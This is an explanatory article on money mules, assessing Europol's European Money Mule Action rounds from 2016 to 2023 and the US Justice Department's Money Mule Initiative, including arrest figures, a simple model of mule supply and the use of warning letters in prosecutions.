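# Police crackdowns on money mules: the European Money Mule Action, the US Money Mule Initiative and their results

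## What money mules do and how a crackdown could reduce their number

A money mule receives money for someone else, usually the proceeds of fraud, and passes it on. Fraudsters first persuade a victim to pay, using a false invoice, an invented investment or an online romance, and then need a mule to receive the payment. Spanish police, in a report by El Periódico de Ceuta, describe mules as a "bridge" between bank accounts.

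Since 2016 Europol, the European Union's police agency, has coordinated repeated operations against money mules under the name European Money Mule Action (EMMA). Since 2018 the US Justice Department has run its own campaigns, now known as the Money Mule Initiative, in which many mules get a warning letter and only a few face prosecution. Authorities in both programmes report finding large numbers of mules. It is much harder to tell whether fewer mules are left afterwards. That depends on what mules do for a fraud group and how fast the group can find new ones.

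### One payment, from the victim to the organiser

In July 2026 the Spanish National Police announced that they had broken up a group accused of €140 million in fraud across several European countries. The group used at least 800 bank accounts and 67 mules, according to SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026). (BEC is business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose by email as an executive or supplier to get a company to pay them.) Newsroom Panama's *Panama Arrests Ringleader of Multi-Million Dollar Fraud that Rocked Europe* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the group worked, with enough detail to reconstruct a payment's route fairly well.

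Before any victim paid, the group brought people from other European countries to Spain to set up companies and open bank accounts there. Police identified 67 of these front people, none of them resident in Spain. An employee in a company's accounts department would then get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for an urgent transfer, and would pay the money into one of the front companies' accounts. To the employee, and probably to the employee's bank, this looked like a payment to an ordinary Spanish business.

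Once the money arrived, the group immediately dispersed it through chains of further transfers. Police seized more than 170 phones and 15 computers, which they believe the group used to make those transfers. If so, many of the mules may have supplied only their names and never handled the money in their accounts. The organisers, at the far end of the chain, run the fraud and keep most of what it earns.

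In other groups, the mules forward the money themselves. The Spanish news site Noudiari describes an earlier case in which mules received the victims' money, kept 2% and sent the rest to other members of the organisation. *Spanish National Police dismantle BEC fraud organisation*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) about what appears to be the same case, gives Nigeria as the money's final destination.

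Organisers use mules rather than receive the money directly because a bank has to know who its customers are, so every account can be traced to somebody. When the victim complains, the first name that police find is the mule's. Mules also slow investigators down. According to Noudiari, the onward transfers are meant to make the accounts harder to block. With each transfer, investigators must approach one more bank, often in another country, while the money keeps moving. In the July 2026 case, police froze about €3 million, roughly 2% of the alleged fraud. A group with 800 accounts can also carry on after suspicious banks block a few dozen.

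Espinoza (2024), in *The Grandparent Scam*, calls this use of people "human layering". The term comes from money laundering, where "layering" means moving funds through many transactions until they are hard to trace to the crime. Fraudsters similarly put enough intermediaries between themselves and the victim to make an investigation slow and expensive. Espinoza argues that a scam spread over enough jurisdictions can cost so much to investigate that most agencies will not take it on.

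### What mules know, and who recruits them

Unwitting mules don't know that the money is criminal. They often believe that they have found a job processing payments from home, or are victims of a romance scam who think they are helping a partner abroad. Other mules suspect a crime because the "employer" has no office, the incoming transfers carry strangers' names, or the pay is oddly good for the work, but they decide not to ask. A third group are paid accomplices, who know that they are selling the use of their name. *53 "mules" arrested in the service of an organization*, a notice from the Spanish tax agency (Agencia Tributaria), describes people who handed over identity data or betting accounts for money so that the leaders of a match-fixing group could place bets under other people's identities.

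A mule can move along this range. Someone who answers a job advertisement in good faith may become suspicious after the third transfer and be a willing accomplice by the tenth. Mules who know what they are doing are also not always free to refuse. Spain in English's *12 arrested in Spain over €4.75m scheme exploiting vulnerable Ukrainian women* (2026) describes a group that first opened accounts with stolen personal data of Spanish citizens and later switched to recruiting women who had fled the war in Ukraine. Police treat those women as exploited, regardless of what they understood about the accounts.

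A recruiter, whom police also call a "herder", finds and directs mules for a criminal group. Recruiters post job offers on social media, tell each mule which account to open and where to send the money, and make sure the mule sends it. In the case that Noudiari describes, two suspects received the information needed to start a fraud and then asked a second tier of members to find the mules. The group of July 2026 had mid-level managers, whom Newsroom Panama calls "mule shepherds", working from Barcelona, Girona and Tarragona. This layer protects the organisers because an arrested mule may know nobody above the recruiter.

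Fraud victims are convenient recruits because they already trust the fraudster. A romance scammer might begin by asking a widow for loans. When her savings run out, he asks her, as a favour, to receive money from a business contact and send it on. The money actually comes from his next victim, so the widow has become a mule without noticing any change in the relationship.

Espinoza's case study describes a scam in which an unwitting mule was killed. In April 2024 prosecutors in Ohio charged an 81-year-old man with murder after he shot a 61-year-old Uber driver. Scammers had threatened his family, demanded money and sent the driver to collect a package from him. He thought she was one of them, but they had deceived her too. She was an unwitting mule, although she had no part in any bank transfer. Espinoza adds that if she had delivered the package, another scammer could have used it to extort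 further help from her. One case cannot show how often victims become mules, but it does show that police who find a mule may be dealing with a suspect, a victim or both.

### Identified, arrested, charged, convicted

The totals from any crackdown need careful reading, partly because identification, arrest, charge and conviction mean different things. An identified mule is someone police or a bank have linked to a mule transaction. An arrest means that police suspect the person of a crime. A charge is a prosecutor's formal accusation, and a conviction means that a court has found the person guilty. Each step needs more evidence than the one before, and many unwitting mules will not and should not go beyond the first.

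Police can identify far more mules than the number of people who are arrested, charged or convicted. In the July 2026 case they identified 67 mules and arrested four people, all alleged managers and operators of the network. Panamá América's *Cuatro detenidos en Portugal, España y Panamá sospechosos de cometer estafas digitales* (2026) reported that all four were in pre-trial custody as suspects, so none had been convicted at that point. The gap was much smaller in the earlier Spanish case, where police investigated 79 people who had made their accounts available and arrested 64. That total depends on the date, as the Majorca Daily Bulletin (2023) reported 31 arrests in what seems to be an earlier stage of the same investigation. The gap was widest in the United States, where the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Landmark Money Mule Initiative* reported action against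 more than 600 mules in late 2019 and criminal charges against just over 30 people, and noted that the charges were only allegations.

A count of mules also doesn't show how much money each one can move. Police traced about €94 million through the network of July 2026, or €1.4 million for each of its 67 mules. The 79 account holders in the earlier case had received a little over €4 million, or about €50,000 each. At 2%, the average mule would have earned about €1,000. Removing one mule from the July 2026 network takes away as much capacity as removing more than 25 from the earlier case.

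More importantly, none of these figures measures the supply of mules, meaning the number of people or accounts available to move criminal money at a given time. If police identify twice as many mules as last year, the supply may have doubled, or police and banks may have searched more thoroughly.

### Four ways a crackdown could work

The most direct way to reduce the number of money mules is to remove them. When police arrest mules or banks close their accounts, the criminal group immediately loses those routes for moving money, even if nobody else hears about it. But the group can recruit replacements, which may be easy if it only needs people with an identity document and a few free hours.

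A crackdown can also frighten people who have not been arrested. In the Justice Department's 2019 announcement, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that the initiative sent a message to everyone engaged in mule activity that "they will be caught and prosecuted". For this to work, people have to hear the message, believe it, and recognise that it applies to them. Unwitting mules do not recognise this, because a woman who thinks she is helping her fiancé does not see herself as a criminal. Publicity may also not reach mules at all. The group of July 2026 brought its mules in from abroad, and a warning in the Spanish press would probably not have reached them before they came. Where fear does work, it matters how long it lasts. Criminologists call the part of a crackdown's effect that persists after it ends residual deterrence.

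Arresting a recruiter seems more effective than arresting a single mule, since one recruiter may bring in dozens. The Spanish police seem to have reasoned this way in July 2026, when they targeted a network's managers. SC Media reports that the police believe the arrests have effectively dismantled the network. They may well be right, but the arrests may not have reduced the demand for mule accounts, which other recruiters can meet. Groups can also change their methods. The group that exploited Ukrainian women switched from using stolen identities to recruiting people, and pressure on recruiters could push a group to use stolen identities instead.

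Finally, police and banks can warn people whom recruiters might deceive. If a bank employee explains to a new "payment agent" that the job is fake, that short conversation may be enough to make the person stop, with no arrest. A public campaign may keep others from answering the advertisement. Warnings won't deter paid accomplices, who already know what they are involved in. They can also fail with romance victims, who have to believe a stranger's letter over someone they love. The best mix of measures therefore depends on which kinds of mules are involved.

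### A simple model of mule supply

Some arithmetic helps to show what these measures could achieve. Suppose that new mules arrive at a steady pace and that a fixed share of the existing ones leave each month, because they quit, their bank closes the account, or police arrest them. The number of mules settles at the level where arrivals and departures balance:

stock = new recruits per month ÷ share leaving per month

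In this invented example, 1,000 people become mules each month and 25% of existing mules leave. The number of mules is steady at 1,000 ÷ 0.25 = 4,000, and the average mule stays for four months. If police remove 1,000 mules in one day, 3,000 remain. Recruitment continues at 1,000 a month, but departures fall to 25% of 3,000, or 750 a month, so the number of mules starts to grow again. If people leave continuously through the month, the shortfall from 4,000 after *t* months is 1,000 × e^(−0.25*t*), which is about 470 after three months and 50 after twelve.

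If the share of mules who leave rises from 25% to 50% and stays there, the number of mules falls by half, to 2,000, and remains at that level. Permanently halving the number of recruits has the same final effect but takes longer.

| Months later | One sweep removes 1,000 | Leaving rate doubles for good | Recruits halve for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 3,530 | 2,450 | 2,940 |
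| 6 | 3,780 | 2,100 | 2,450 |
| 12 | 3,950 | 2,000 | 2,100 |

*Number of mules in the invented example, rounded.*

The sweep does better for only about a month. Repeating it every year would make the number of mules about 8% lower on average than with no sweeps, although each sweep removes up to a quarter of all mules. Most of the people caught would have stopped within a few months anyway.

The four ways act on different parts of the formula. A single round of arrests cuts the number of mules once, while steady detection by banks raises the share who leave every month. Arresting recruiters reduces the number of new mules. Fear and information can persuade some mules to stop and some recruits never to start, but the effect of a temporary scare fades, much as that of a sweep does. If the sweep in the example also frightened off a fifth of new recruits for three months, the gap at the end of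 those months would be about 890 instead of 470, but it would be under 100 a year after the sweep.

The model favours the police in one respect because it leaves out any reaction by recruiters. A group that needs a certain number of accounts will presumably recruit harder when it loses some. If recruiters brought in an extra 500 people a month after the sweep, they would close the gap in about seven weeks.

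The calculation may understate the effect of a crackdown, because the 25% monthly departure rate is invented and the true rate could be far lower, particularly among professionals with a dozen accounts each. If only 5% of mules left each month, the average mule would stay for twenty months, and 200 recruits a month would be enough to keep the number of mules at 4,000. A year after a sweep that removed 1,000 of them, there would still be about 550 fewer mules than before it.

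## The European Money Mule Action since 2016

In the first European Money Mule Action (EMMA 1), police in eight European countries searched for money mules over the same five days in February 2016. They identified nearly 700 mules, interviewed 198 suspects and arrested 81 people, according to Wired-Gov's *Europe-wide action targets money mule schemes* (2016), which reprints the organisers' announcement. The organisers have since published results for eight more rounds. In the latest of these, in 2023, police and banks identified more than 10,000 mules.

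### Who runs EMMA

Europol, Eurojust and the European Banking Federation (EBF) set up EMMA, according to Europol's *European Money Mule Action leads to 1 803 arrests* (2021). Europol collects intelligence from national police forces and looks for links between their cases, but its officers cannot arrest anyone. Eurojust, the EU agency through which prosecutors from different countries work together, handles the legal side of cross-border cases. The EBF represents national banking associations, through which it can reach thousands of banks.

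The idea for EMMA came from the Netherlands, where police, prosecutors and banks had been running joint actions against mules for some years. The 2016 announcement calls the Dutch model successful but gives no figures. The Dutch went on to lead EMMA.

EMMA is part of a larger EU programme, the European Multidisciplinary Platform Against Criminal Threats (EMPACT). Under EMPACT, EU governments agree for several years at a time which kinds of serious crime to fight together. Each of these priorities has an operational action plan that lists the joint actions countries intend to carry out. EMMA started as a pilot project in the plan for payment fraud and later moved to the plan for online fraud. Because it is a recurring action in these plans and not a permanent police unit, it could end without a formal decision to abolish it.

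### What happens in a round

The European Money Mule Action (EMMA) exists largely to bring together information held by police and banks in different countries. Suppose a woman in Vienna pays a deposit on a holiday flat that doesn't exist. The money goes to an account in Lisbon, and the account holder forwards it to Warsaw. Austrian police have a victim, a Portuguese bank has a customer with one odd transfer, and Polish police may already have a file on the man who received the money. Each of them holds only part of the case, and that part looks minor by itself.

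Preparation starts well before the action. For EMMA 1, Europol and Eurojust held three meetings in The Hague where countries compared how they deal with mules. Banks then report suspicious transactions to their national police, who can also ask a bank to search its records for signs of a possible mule. From these reports, police try to work out who belongs to which network and decide case by case what to do. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* (2023) mentions arrests, seizures, house searches and interviews.

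Meanwhile Europol looks for connections across borders. During EMMA 3 it ran a command post that checked incoming names against its databases in real time, according to *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week* (2017) from the Spanish Banking Association (AEB). Eurojust ran a second centre that helped to forward European Investigation Orders, which allow a prosecutor in one EU country to have the authorities in another gather evidence. In the invented example, this is when someone might notice that the Lisbon account and the Warsaw file belong together.

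Companies other than banks also take part. Western Union, Microsoft and Fourthline, which checks customers' identities for financial firms, joined EMMA 7. The partners in EMMA 9 included the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the travel site Tripadvisor. Tripadvisor probably took part because bogus holiday rentals were among the frauds that investigators traced to mule accounts in that round.

At the end of a round, the organisers publish their totals and start an awareness campaign. The campaign has used the slogan #DontBeAMule since EMMA 3. The organisers offered the campaign material in 19 languages in 2017 and in 26 by 2022. They use it to explain how recruiters approach people, often by befriending them online or offering easy money, and to advise anyone already involved to stop transferring money and contact their bank and the police.

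### The nine rounds

The first three rounds lasted five days each. EU Reporter lists 16 European countries, the FBI and the US Secret Service as participants in EMMA 2 in November 2016, and SecurityWeek reports that 106 banks and private partners took part. A year later, in EMMA 3, police began to look systematically for recruiters as well as mules.

EMMA 4, which ran from September to November 2018, was the first long round. EU Reporter's *#DontBeAMule* (2018) reports more than 26,000 suspicious transactions, still the highest figure for any round. Eurojust's *Over 1 500 money mules identified in worldwide money laundering sting* (2018) still calls the operation an "action week", although it gives its length as three months. EMMA 5 (AEB, 2019) and EMMA 6 (European Banking Federation, *422 arrested and 4,031 money mules identified in global crackdown*, 2020) kept the autumn schedule.

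| Round | Dates | Countries | Banks and partners | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA 1 | 22–26 February 2016 | 8, plus supporters | over 70 | nearly 700 | – | 81 | – |
| EMMA 2 | 14–18 November 2016 | 17 | 106 | 580 | – | 178 | €23m lost |
| EMMA 3 | 20–24 November 2017 | 26 | 257 | 766 | 59 | 159 | almost €31m lost |
| EMMA 4 | September–November 2018 | 30 | over 300 | 1,504 | 140 | 168 | €36.1m prevented |
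| EMMA 5 | September–November 2019 | 31 | over 650 | 3,833 | 386 | 228 | €12.9m prevented |
| EMMA 6 | September–November 2020 | 26 | over 500 | 4,031 | 227 | 422 | €33.5m prevented |
| EMMA 7 | 15 September–30 November 2021 | 27 | about 400 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | €67.5m prevented |
| EMMA 8 | mid-September–end of November 2022 | 25 | about 1,800 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | €17.5m intercepted |
| EMMA 9 | June, October and November 2023 | 26 | 2,822 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | over €32m prevented |

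*Results as the organisers announced them. A dash means that there is no figure.*

The last column mixes different measures. For EMMA 2 and EMMA 3, the organisers gave the losses in transactions that banks reported, which is money that victims had already paid. From EMMA 4 onwards, they estimated the losses they had prevented, except in EMMA 8, where Europol's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) refers to money "intercepted". For EMMA 9, OCCRP's *Global Operation Targets Money Mules* puts the reported losses at more than €100 million and the further losses prevented at more than €32 million. On those figures, about three-quarters of the combined total had already been lost.

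The headline on the EMMA 9 results refers to "jail time" for 1,013 money mules, but the text reports 1,013 arrests. The organisers did not say how many of those people were charged or convicted, and could not have known, since they published the results within weeks of the last arrests. The number may also include recruiters, because the text calls those arrested "individuals".

The announcement for EMMA 5 was unclear about who was arrested. According to the European Banking Federation's *More than 650 banks support global action against money laundering* (2019), police identified 3,833 mules "alongside 386 money mule recruiters, of which 228 were arrested". The Sofia Globe's *Europol* (2019) reported in its headline that 228 recruiters were arrested, whereas the Spanish banks took 228 as the total number of arrests. The Spanish reading is probably right, because the other rounds all give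 a single arrest total and 228 falls between the previous year's 168 and the following year's 422. If The Sofia Globe was right, police arrested 59% of the recruiters they identified, which would be an extraordinarily high share.

### Arrests and recruiters per hundred mules

Dividing the totals by the number of identified mules makes the rounds somewhat easier to compare.

| Round | Arrests per 100 mules | Recruiters per 100 mules | Reported transactions per mule |
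|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA 1 | about 12 | – | – |
| EMMA 2 | 30.7 | – | – |
| EMMA 3 | 20.8 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| EMMA 4 | 11.2 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
| EMMA 5 | 5.9 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| EMMA 6 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| EMMA 7 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| EMMA 8 | 28.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| EMMA 9 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

*Calculated from the published totals.*

Over all nine rounds, police made about 6,500 arrests and identified about 49,000 mules, or 13 arrests for every hundred mules identified. Some people may be counted more than once, since the organisers did not say whether they excluded those already found in earlier rounds. Even in EMMA 2, which had the highest ratio, police arrested fewer than a third as many people as they identified.

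Little is known about what happened to the mules who were identified but not arrested. Police questioned 380 suspects in EMMA 2 and 409 in EMMA 3, more than half of the mules identified in each round, but the announcements from EMMA 4 on omit this figure. A mule who was not arrested may have lost an account, received a warning, become a witness or heard nothing. A low arrest ratio is not necessarily a failure, since some of these mules are unwitting, but the number of mules identified cannot be treated as the number stopped.

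Police identified 386 recruiters in 2019 and 474 in 2023, while the number of mules almost tripled. In EMMA 7 they found one recruiter for every 57 mules. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that starts with bank reports, because a bank can see the account that received stolen money but not the person who sent the account holder instructions through a messaging app. To find that person, police have to examine phones and question mules, which more bank reports do little to speed up. Finding so few recruiters is also a weakness of the operation, since a recruiter is usually a more valuable arrest than a mule. The organisers have never published how many recruiters police arrested, unless The Sofia Globe's reading of EMMA 5 is correct.

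### Why the totals are not a trend

The number of identified mules rose fifteenfold between EMMA 1 and EMMA 9. Almost everything about the operation changed over that period, so the increase does not show that mules became far more common or that police became far better at catching them.

Rounds grew from one week to several months, and the number of banks rose from about 70 to 2,822. Longer rounds and more banks would raise the totals on their own, but they don't explain all of the changes. EMMA 7 found more than four times as many mules as EMMA 5 or EMMA 6, with fewer banks than either. In EMMA 8, the number of mules fell by half even though the number of banks more than quadrupled.

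It is unclear what the number of participating banks measures. The EBF describes the 2,822 institutions in EMMA 9 as collaborating with the police, while EMPACT's results for 2023 list the same 2,822 as institutions "helped". Together they reported 10,736 transactions, an average of fewer than four each, compared with nearly 90 per bank in EMMA 4. Many of the 2023 institutions probably received information and had little or nothing to report.

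The participating countries also changed. France took part in EMMA 2, EMMA 3 and EMMA 4 but is not listed for EMMA 6 to EMMA 9. Germany is listed for EMMA 7 but not for EMMA 6, EMMA 8 or EMMA 9. These are the two most populous countries in the EU, so the "Europe-wide" total for 2023 leaves out a large part of Europe but includes Colombia, Singapore and Australia. The organisers publish no breakdown by country, so nobody can subtract the newcomers' figures from the totals and compare the rest.

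The meaning of "identified" may also have changed. In EMMA 4, banks reported more than 17 transactions for each mule identified. In EMMA 7, they reported 7,000 transactions, while police and banks identified 18,351 mules. Mules can outnumber reported transactions because one payment can pass through several accounts and police can add mules from investigations that were already open. But the number of transactions per mule fell about fortyfold in three years, which is too much to explain by mules becoming less active. The two rounds must have counted different things, or the same things in very different ways. Countries probably count differently as well. In EMMA 9, Italy accounted for a quarter of the reported transactions but only 8% of the mules, based on figures in Polizia di Stato's *EMMA 9*.

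EMMA 7 and EMMA 8 are the most comparable operations, since both ran from mid-September to the end of November with 24 countries taking part. Between EMMA 7 and EMMA 8, the number of mules identified fell by 52%, new investigations by 34% and the amount of money stopped by 74%, while arrests rose by 37%. The organisers would surely have announced it if the actual number of mules had halved in a year. They offered no explanation for the fall, and the number identified rose again in EMMA 9. Germany's absence could account for some of the fall. A backlog of old cases that police cleared in 2021 could account for more, although that is a guess.

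The totals are also provisional. The EMMA 4, EMMA 5 and EMMA 9 announcements give the arrests made "so far", while hundreds or thousands of investigations were still open. No complete totals seem to have followed. Participants sometimes disagree on basic facts too. The EBF lists 26 countries in EMMA 9, EMPACT counts 27 and the Italian police 28. The EBF dates the round to June, October and November, while the Slovenian Police (2023) give 15 September to 30 November. Each discrepancy is minor, but together they make it unwise to draw conclusions from a difference of 10% or 20% between rounds.

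### The organisers' case for EMMA

The organisers have always emphasised cooperation over arrests. According to the EBF's account of EMMA 9, the primary goal was to exchange information across borders. When EMMA began, the federation's chief executive, Wim Mijs, argued that banks and police have to work together internationally because criminals ignore borders. He attributed the partnership's success to "trust, feedback and follow-up". Without feedback, a bank that reports a customer cannot learn whether its suspicion was right, and so cannot get better at spotting mules.

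Koen Hermans of Eurojust's Dutch office said that EMMA ends criminal activity at an early stage. Mules handle the money soon after the victim pays, when it may still be possible to freeze it. Michèle Coninsx, then Eurojust's president, wanted to "hit hard" at the moment of recruitment. Rob Wainwright, then Europol's director, emphasized prevention more and described mules as people whom criminals had duped. Both attitudes remain in the campaign material. In 2021 Europol warned that ignorance is no excuse and, in the same paragraph, said it hoped to spare "innocent bystanders".

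The money saved may be the best evidence in EMMA's favour. The organisers' figures for losses prevented or intercepted total about €200 million across the six rounds from EMMA 4 to EMMA 9. The announcements do not explain how these estimates were made, and banks would have blocked some of the payments without EMMA. Still, each transfer that a bank stops saves a victim money, even if the fraudsters quickly replace the mule. The Australian Federal Police's *Eighteen Australians arrested, millions in stolen cash returned to victims* reports that police returned more than A$2.6 million to victims in Australia in the operation that included EMMA 9.

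It is harder to tell whether EMMA reduces the number of mules. If police and banks only gather a year's worth of suspects into one autumn, a round works like the single sweep in the earlier model, and its effect soon fades. EMMA would do much better if it changed what banks and police do for the rest of the year, for instance if a bank that learned to recognise mule accounts in October was still closing them in March. The emphasis on sharing information suggests that the organisers hope for something like this, and the EBF describes EMMA 6 as part of a "yearlong operation". But they have not published how many reports banks make between rounds, or how long a mule account stays open now compared with 2016, so a lasting benefit is plausible but unproven.

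### After 2023

No results of a tenth round seem to have appeared, although three autumns have now passed. The gap is noticeable because the Australian police called EMMA "annual" and the Slovenian police wrote of a ninth consecutive year.

It is fairly clear from EMPACT's own results that EMMA was no longer part of its work by 2025. The online fraud page for 2023 listed 1,018 arrests, 1,013 from EMMA and five from an action on crime around sporting events. The same page for 2025 lists 11 arrests and does not mention EMMA. Investigations fell from 6,269 to 17 between the two years. The 2025 highlights cover investment fraud, phishing, criminals' misuse of AI and prevention.

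The 2025 results give little sign that another part of the programme took EMMA over. The most natural candidate is the part for criminal finances and money laundering. Its 2025 page records 211 arrests, which could include those from a small EMMA round, but only 13 new investigations, whereas even EMMA 4 led to 837. The two operations that the page highlights targeted Chinese money-laundering networks and an underground bank with links to migrant smuggling. EMMA is also missing from the eight joint action days for 2025, which are coordinated operations that EMPACT reports separately.

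So there was almost certainly no round within EMPACT in 2025 on the scale of those in 2021, 2022 or 2023. The factsheets depend on what the countries in charge submit, so those countries could have left such a round out, but that would be a very large omission. The position for 2024 is less certain, because police may have held a smaller round and published nothing. No one has publicly explained why EMMA stopped, if it did. EMPACT may have decided that arresting a thousand low-level account holders was a poor use of investigators' time, or the Dutch may have stopped organising it.

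Work against mules continues at national level. In September 2025 Irish banks launched a campaign aimed at students, according to the country's banking federation (BPFI, 2025). In October 2026 Latvia's State Police arrested 11 suspected mules and couriers, some of them minors, as Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026) reports. One was a man born in 1959 who collected cash from fraud victims and carried some of it abroad. He told police that he had accepted a job with a foreign company and had never met his employer. Bank reports would not easily expose someone like him, because the cash he collected did not need to pass through his account.

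### Refugees and invented people

In 2023, EMMA's investigators also described several newer methods criminals used to recruit mules. Some groups gave young people gift cards and had them buy electronics, which the groups then resold online. Others posed as bank staff, visited elderly people at home and persuaded them to open new accounts. One EU country found that criminals were increasingly targeting refugees from Ukraine and forcing them to open bank accounts.

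That last pattern was still present in 2025. In June of that year, police held an action day against the group that exploited Ukrainian women in Spain. Spain in English reported in March 2026 that the case involved 12 arrests and a scheme worth €4.75 million. The women closely fit the 2023 description. A recent refugee can open an account because she has genuine papers and a legal right to stay, but she may have little money, few contacts and a poor grasp of local banking rules. One case cannot show whether the practice grew or shrank after EMMA 9, but police were still acting against a group that used the method at least a year and a half after they and the banks had learned of it.

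Ukrainians have also been suspects in such cases. In 2024 and 2025, police in five countries acted against a network of mostly Ukrainian couriers who moved cash for other criminals. EMPACT accuses them of abusing temporary protection, the status that lets people who fled the war live in the EU. Police arrested 28 suspects and found €8.2 million in cash. A bank or police officer who meets a Ukrainian with an unusual amount of money therefore cannot assume that the person is a victim or that they are an accomplice.

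The other warning from EMMA 9 was that investigators had seen criminals use artificial intelligence to create fake identities and pass banks' identity checks for opening accounts online. The EBF does not say how many such accounts there were or describe a particular case, so this is evidence that the method was in use in 2023, but not that it was common. If the method spreads, it would undermine EMMA's approach, because police who trace a payment to a fake customer have nobody to interview or arrest, and awareness campaigns have no potential recruit to dissuade. The bank can still close the account, but the criminals can create another identity without recruiting anyone.

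The group in Spain moved in the opposite direction, from stolen identities to real women, although AI tools for faking documents and faces were already available. The group still found frightened people with valid passports more useful than false identities, perhaps because banks had become better at detecting stolen data, or perhaps because it wanted account holders who could answer a bank's questions in person.

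## The US Money Mule Initiative and its warning letters

American agencies deal with almost every money mule they find by sending a letter. In the campaign that ended in May 2024, they acted against more than 3,000 mules, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules*. They sent about 2,970 letters telling recipients that they were helping fraudsters, and prosecutors charged just over 20 people with crimes.

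Fraudsters overseas need American mules both to hide the trail and to collect money inside the United States. Blaesi-Freed (2021) points out in *Insight into International Fraud* that victims are more willing to send money to a US address or bank account, and that someone in another country can't easily open an American bank account. A supposed lottery official, for example, is more believable with an account in Ohio than with one abroad. Blaesi-Freed was an assistant director of the Justice Department's Consumer Protection Branch, which coordinated the campaigns with the FBI and the Postal Inspection Service, the post office's police force.

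### How a campaign works

Federal agencies concentrate on mule cases for two or three months. The three coordinators always take part, and the other participants depend on what fraudsters are stealing. The inspectors general of the Labor Department and the Small Business Administration joined when criminals were using mules to collect pandemic unemployment benefits and business loans. Postal inspectors are always needed because some victims send cash or cheques by post.

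Agents usually learn of a mule when a bank, a money-transfer company or a shop that sells gift cards notices something odd, or when a victim gives police the name of the person they paid. The Justice Department's COPS Office, which advises local police, described the next steps in guidance from February 2021. An officer estimates how much money the person has moved and judges whether they know it came from crime. Before approaching them, the officer checks that no other agency is investigating the same person, since a visit could ruin a larger case.

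For mules who seem complicit, the guidance suggests a full criminal investigation. If police lack the capacity for one, or a gentler approach seems right, they can interview the mule and serve a letter instead. The number of letters therefore includes some accomplices whom police were too busy to investigate, as well as unwitting mules.

A letter probably matters most to mules who have had reasons for suspicion but ignored them. *Money Mules*, a 2019 notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), calls them "witting" mules and gives the example of people who open more accounts after bank staff have warned them.

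The work is spread thinly across the country. In 2019, agencies found mules in more than 85 of the 94 federal court districts. *Law Enforcement Disrupts Networks Used to Transfer Fraud Proceeds*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Arizona, reports that agencies in Arizona took about 52 actions during a later three-month campaign. That is close to the 43 or so each district would have if 4,000 actions were divided evenly.

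Each campaign also includes education. In 2023 the federal regulator of futures markets warned the public about "wrong number" texts, in which a stranger starts a conversation, apparently by accident, and later boasts of profits from cryptocurrency. In 2024 the Justice Department and postal inspectors held a webinar to help banks spot mules.

### What a letter contains and how prosecutors can use it

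Warning letters are short and plain. The agency tells the recipient that it believes they have been helping a fraud, names the kind of fraud and briefly explains how it works. It then warns that they could face serious criminal or civil consequences if they continue. Agents often ask the recipient to sign the letter to acknowledge receipt.

The signature matters because a prosecutor bringing a money-laundering charge has to prove that the defendant knew the money came from a crime. Mules can often say, sometimes truthfully, that they didn't know, but this is much harder to believe after they have signed a warning. The COPS Office explains that the government can then show that the person knew about the warning and carried on anyway.

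The signed warning letter helps prosecutors mainly with transfers made after it. For earlier transfers, they still need other evidence, such as messages or forged invoices. A signature also does not prove that the recipient, who may be a romance-scam victim, believed the agents.

A California case shows how prosecutors can use a warning letter and how long that can take. In 2019 investigators learned that a woman in Westminster had received $103,350 from a victim of business email compromise. FBI agents interviewed her that May, told her that she was moving the proceeds of fraud and gave her a warning letter, which she signed. In *Westminster Woman Charged in Federal Indictment Alleging She Acted as ‘Money Mule’*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California alleges that she then received more than $1.8 million from fraud victims between July 2019 and April 2021. The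 indictment singles out transfers worth more than $560,000, all made more than a year after she signed the letter.

A grand jury indicted her in February 2023, almost four years after the letter, and she pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, the letter strengthened the prosecutors' case but did not protect the later victims, who lost about 17 times the amount of the transfer that first drew attention to her.

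### Civil suits and criminal charges

Agencies can also file a civil suit, in which they ask a judge to order a mule to stop but don't accuse them of a crime. Blaesi-Freed reports that the 2021 campaign included such suits against people who had already received a warning.

In May 2023 federal prosecutors in eastern Pennsylvania sued three alleged mules in lottery frauds run from Jamaica and Nigeria. All three agreed to permanent injunctions, according to a prosecutors' statement reprinted in the SCARS Institute's *Money Mules Initiative by the United States Department of Justice* (2023). The injunctions bar them from helping with any lottery or prize scheme and from taking part in any money-transmitting business. A civil suit requires less proof than a criminal case and does not give the mule a criminal record. But it has more force than a warning letter, because a judge can hold anyone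 who breaks an injunction in contempt of court.

Criminal charges can bring much heavier penalties. IC3 lists mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft among the possible charges, with penalties of up to 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Actual sentences are usually well below the maximum but still severe. In March 2026, a man who had collected gold from couriers received a four-year sentence in St. Louis and an order to repay $6.6 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Missouri (*Five Sentenced for Helping Overseas Scammers Defraud Elderly Victims*).

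The department's 2024 results highlighted an earlier case from the same district that involved college students. Fraudsters posing as technical support staff persuaded elderly people across the country to hand over their savings. Prosecutors say one defendant recruited students to collect the money and open bank accounts, while two others gave the couriers their assignments. The Department of Justice says the recruits opened accounts using the names and passports of Taiwanese citizens.

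The first person charged was a student from Taiwan, who pleaded not guilty. He allegedly earned $500 to $1,000 for each pick-up and collected $40,000 in Colorado and another $40,000 in Oregon before travelling to Missouri. His pay for those two jobs would have been 1.25% to 2.5% of the money, close to the 2% that mules kept in the Spanish case described earlier. He then allegedly used a counterfeit passport to deposit cash at a bank and withdrew it as cashier's cheques, which a bank issues and guarantees.

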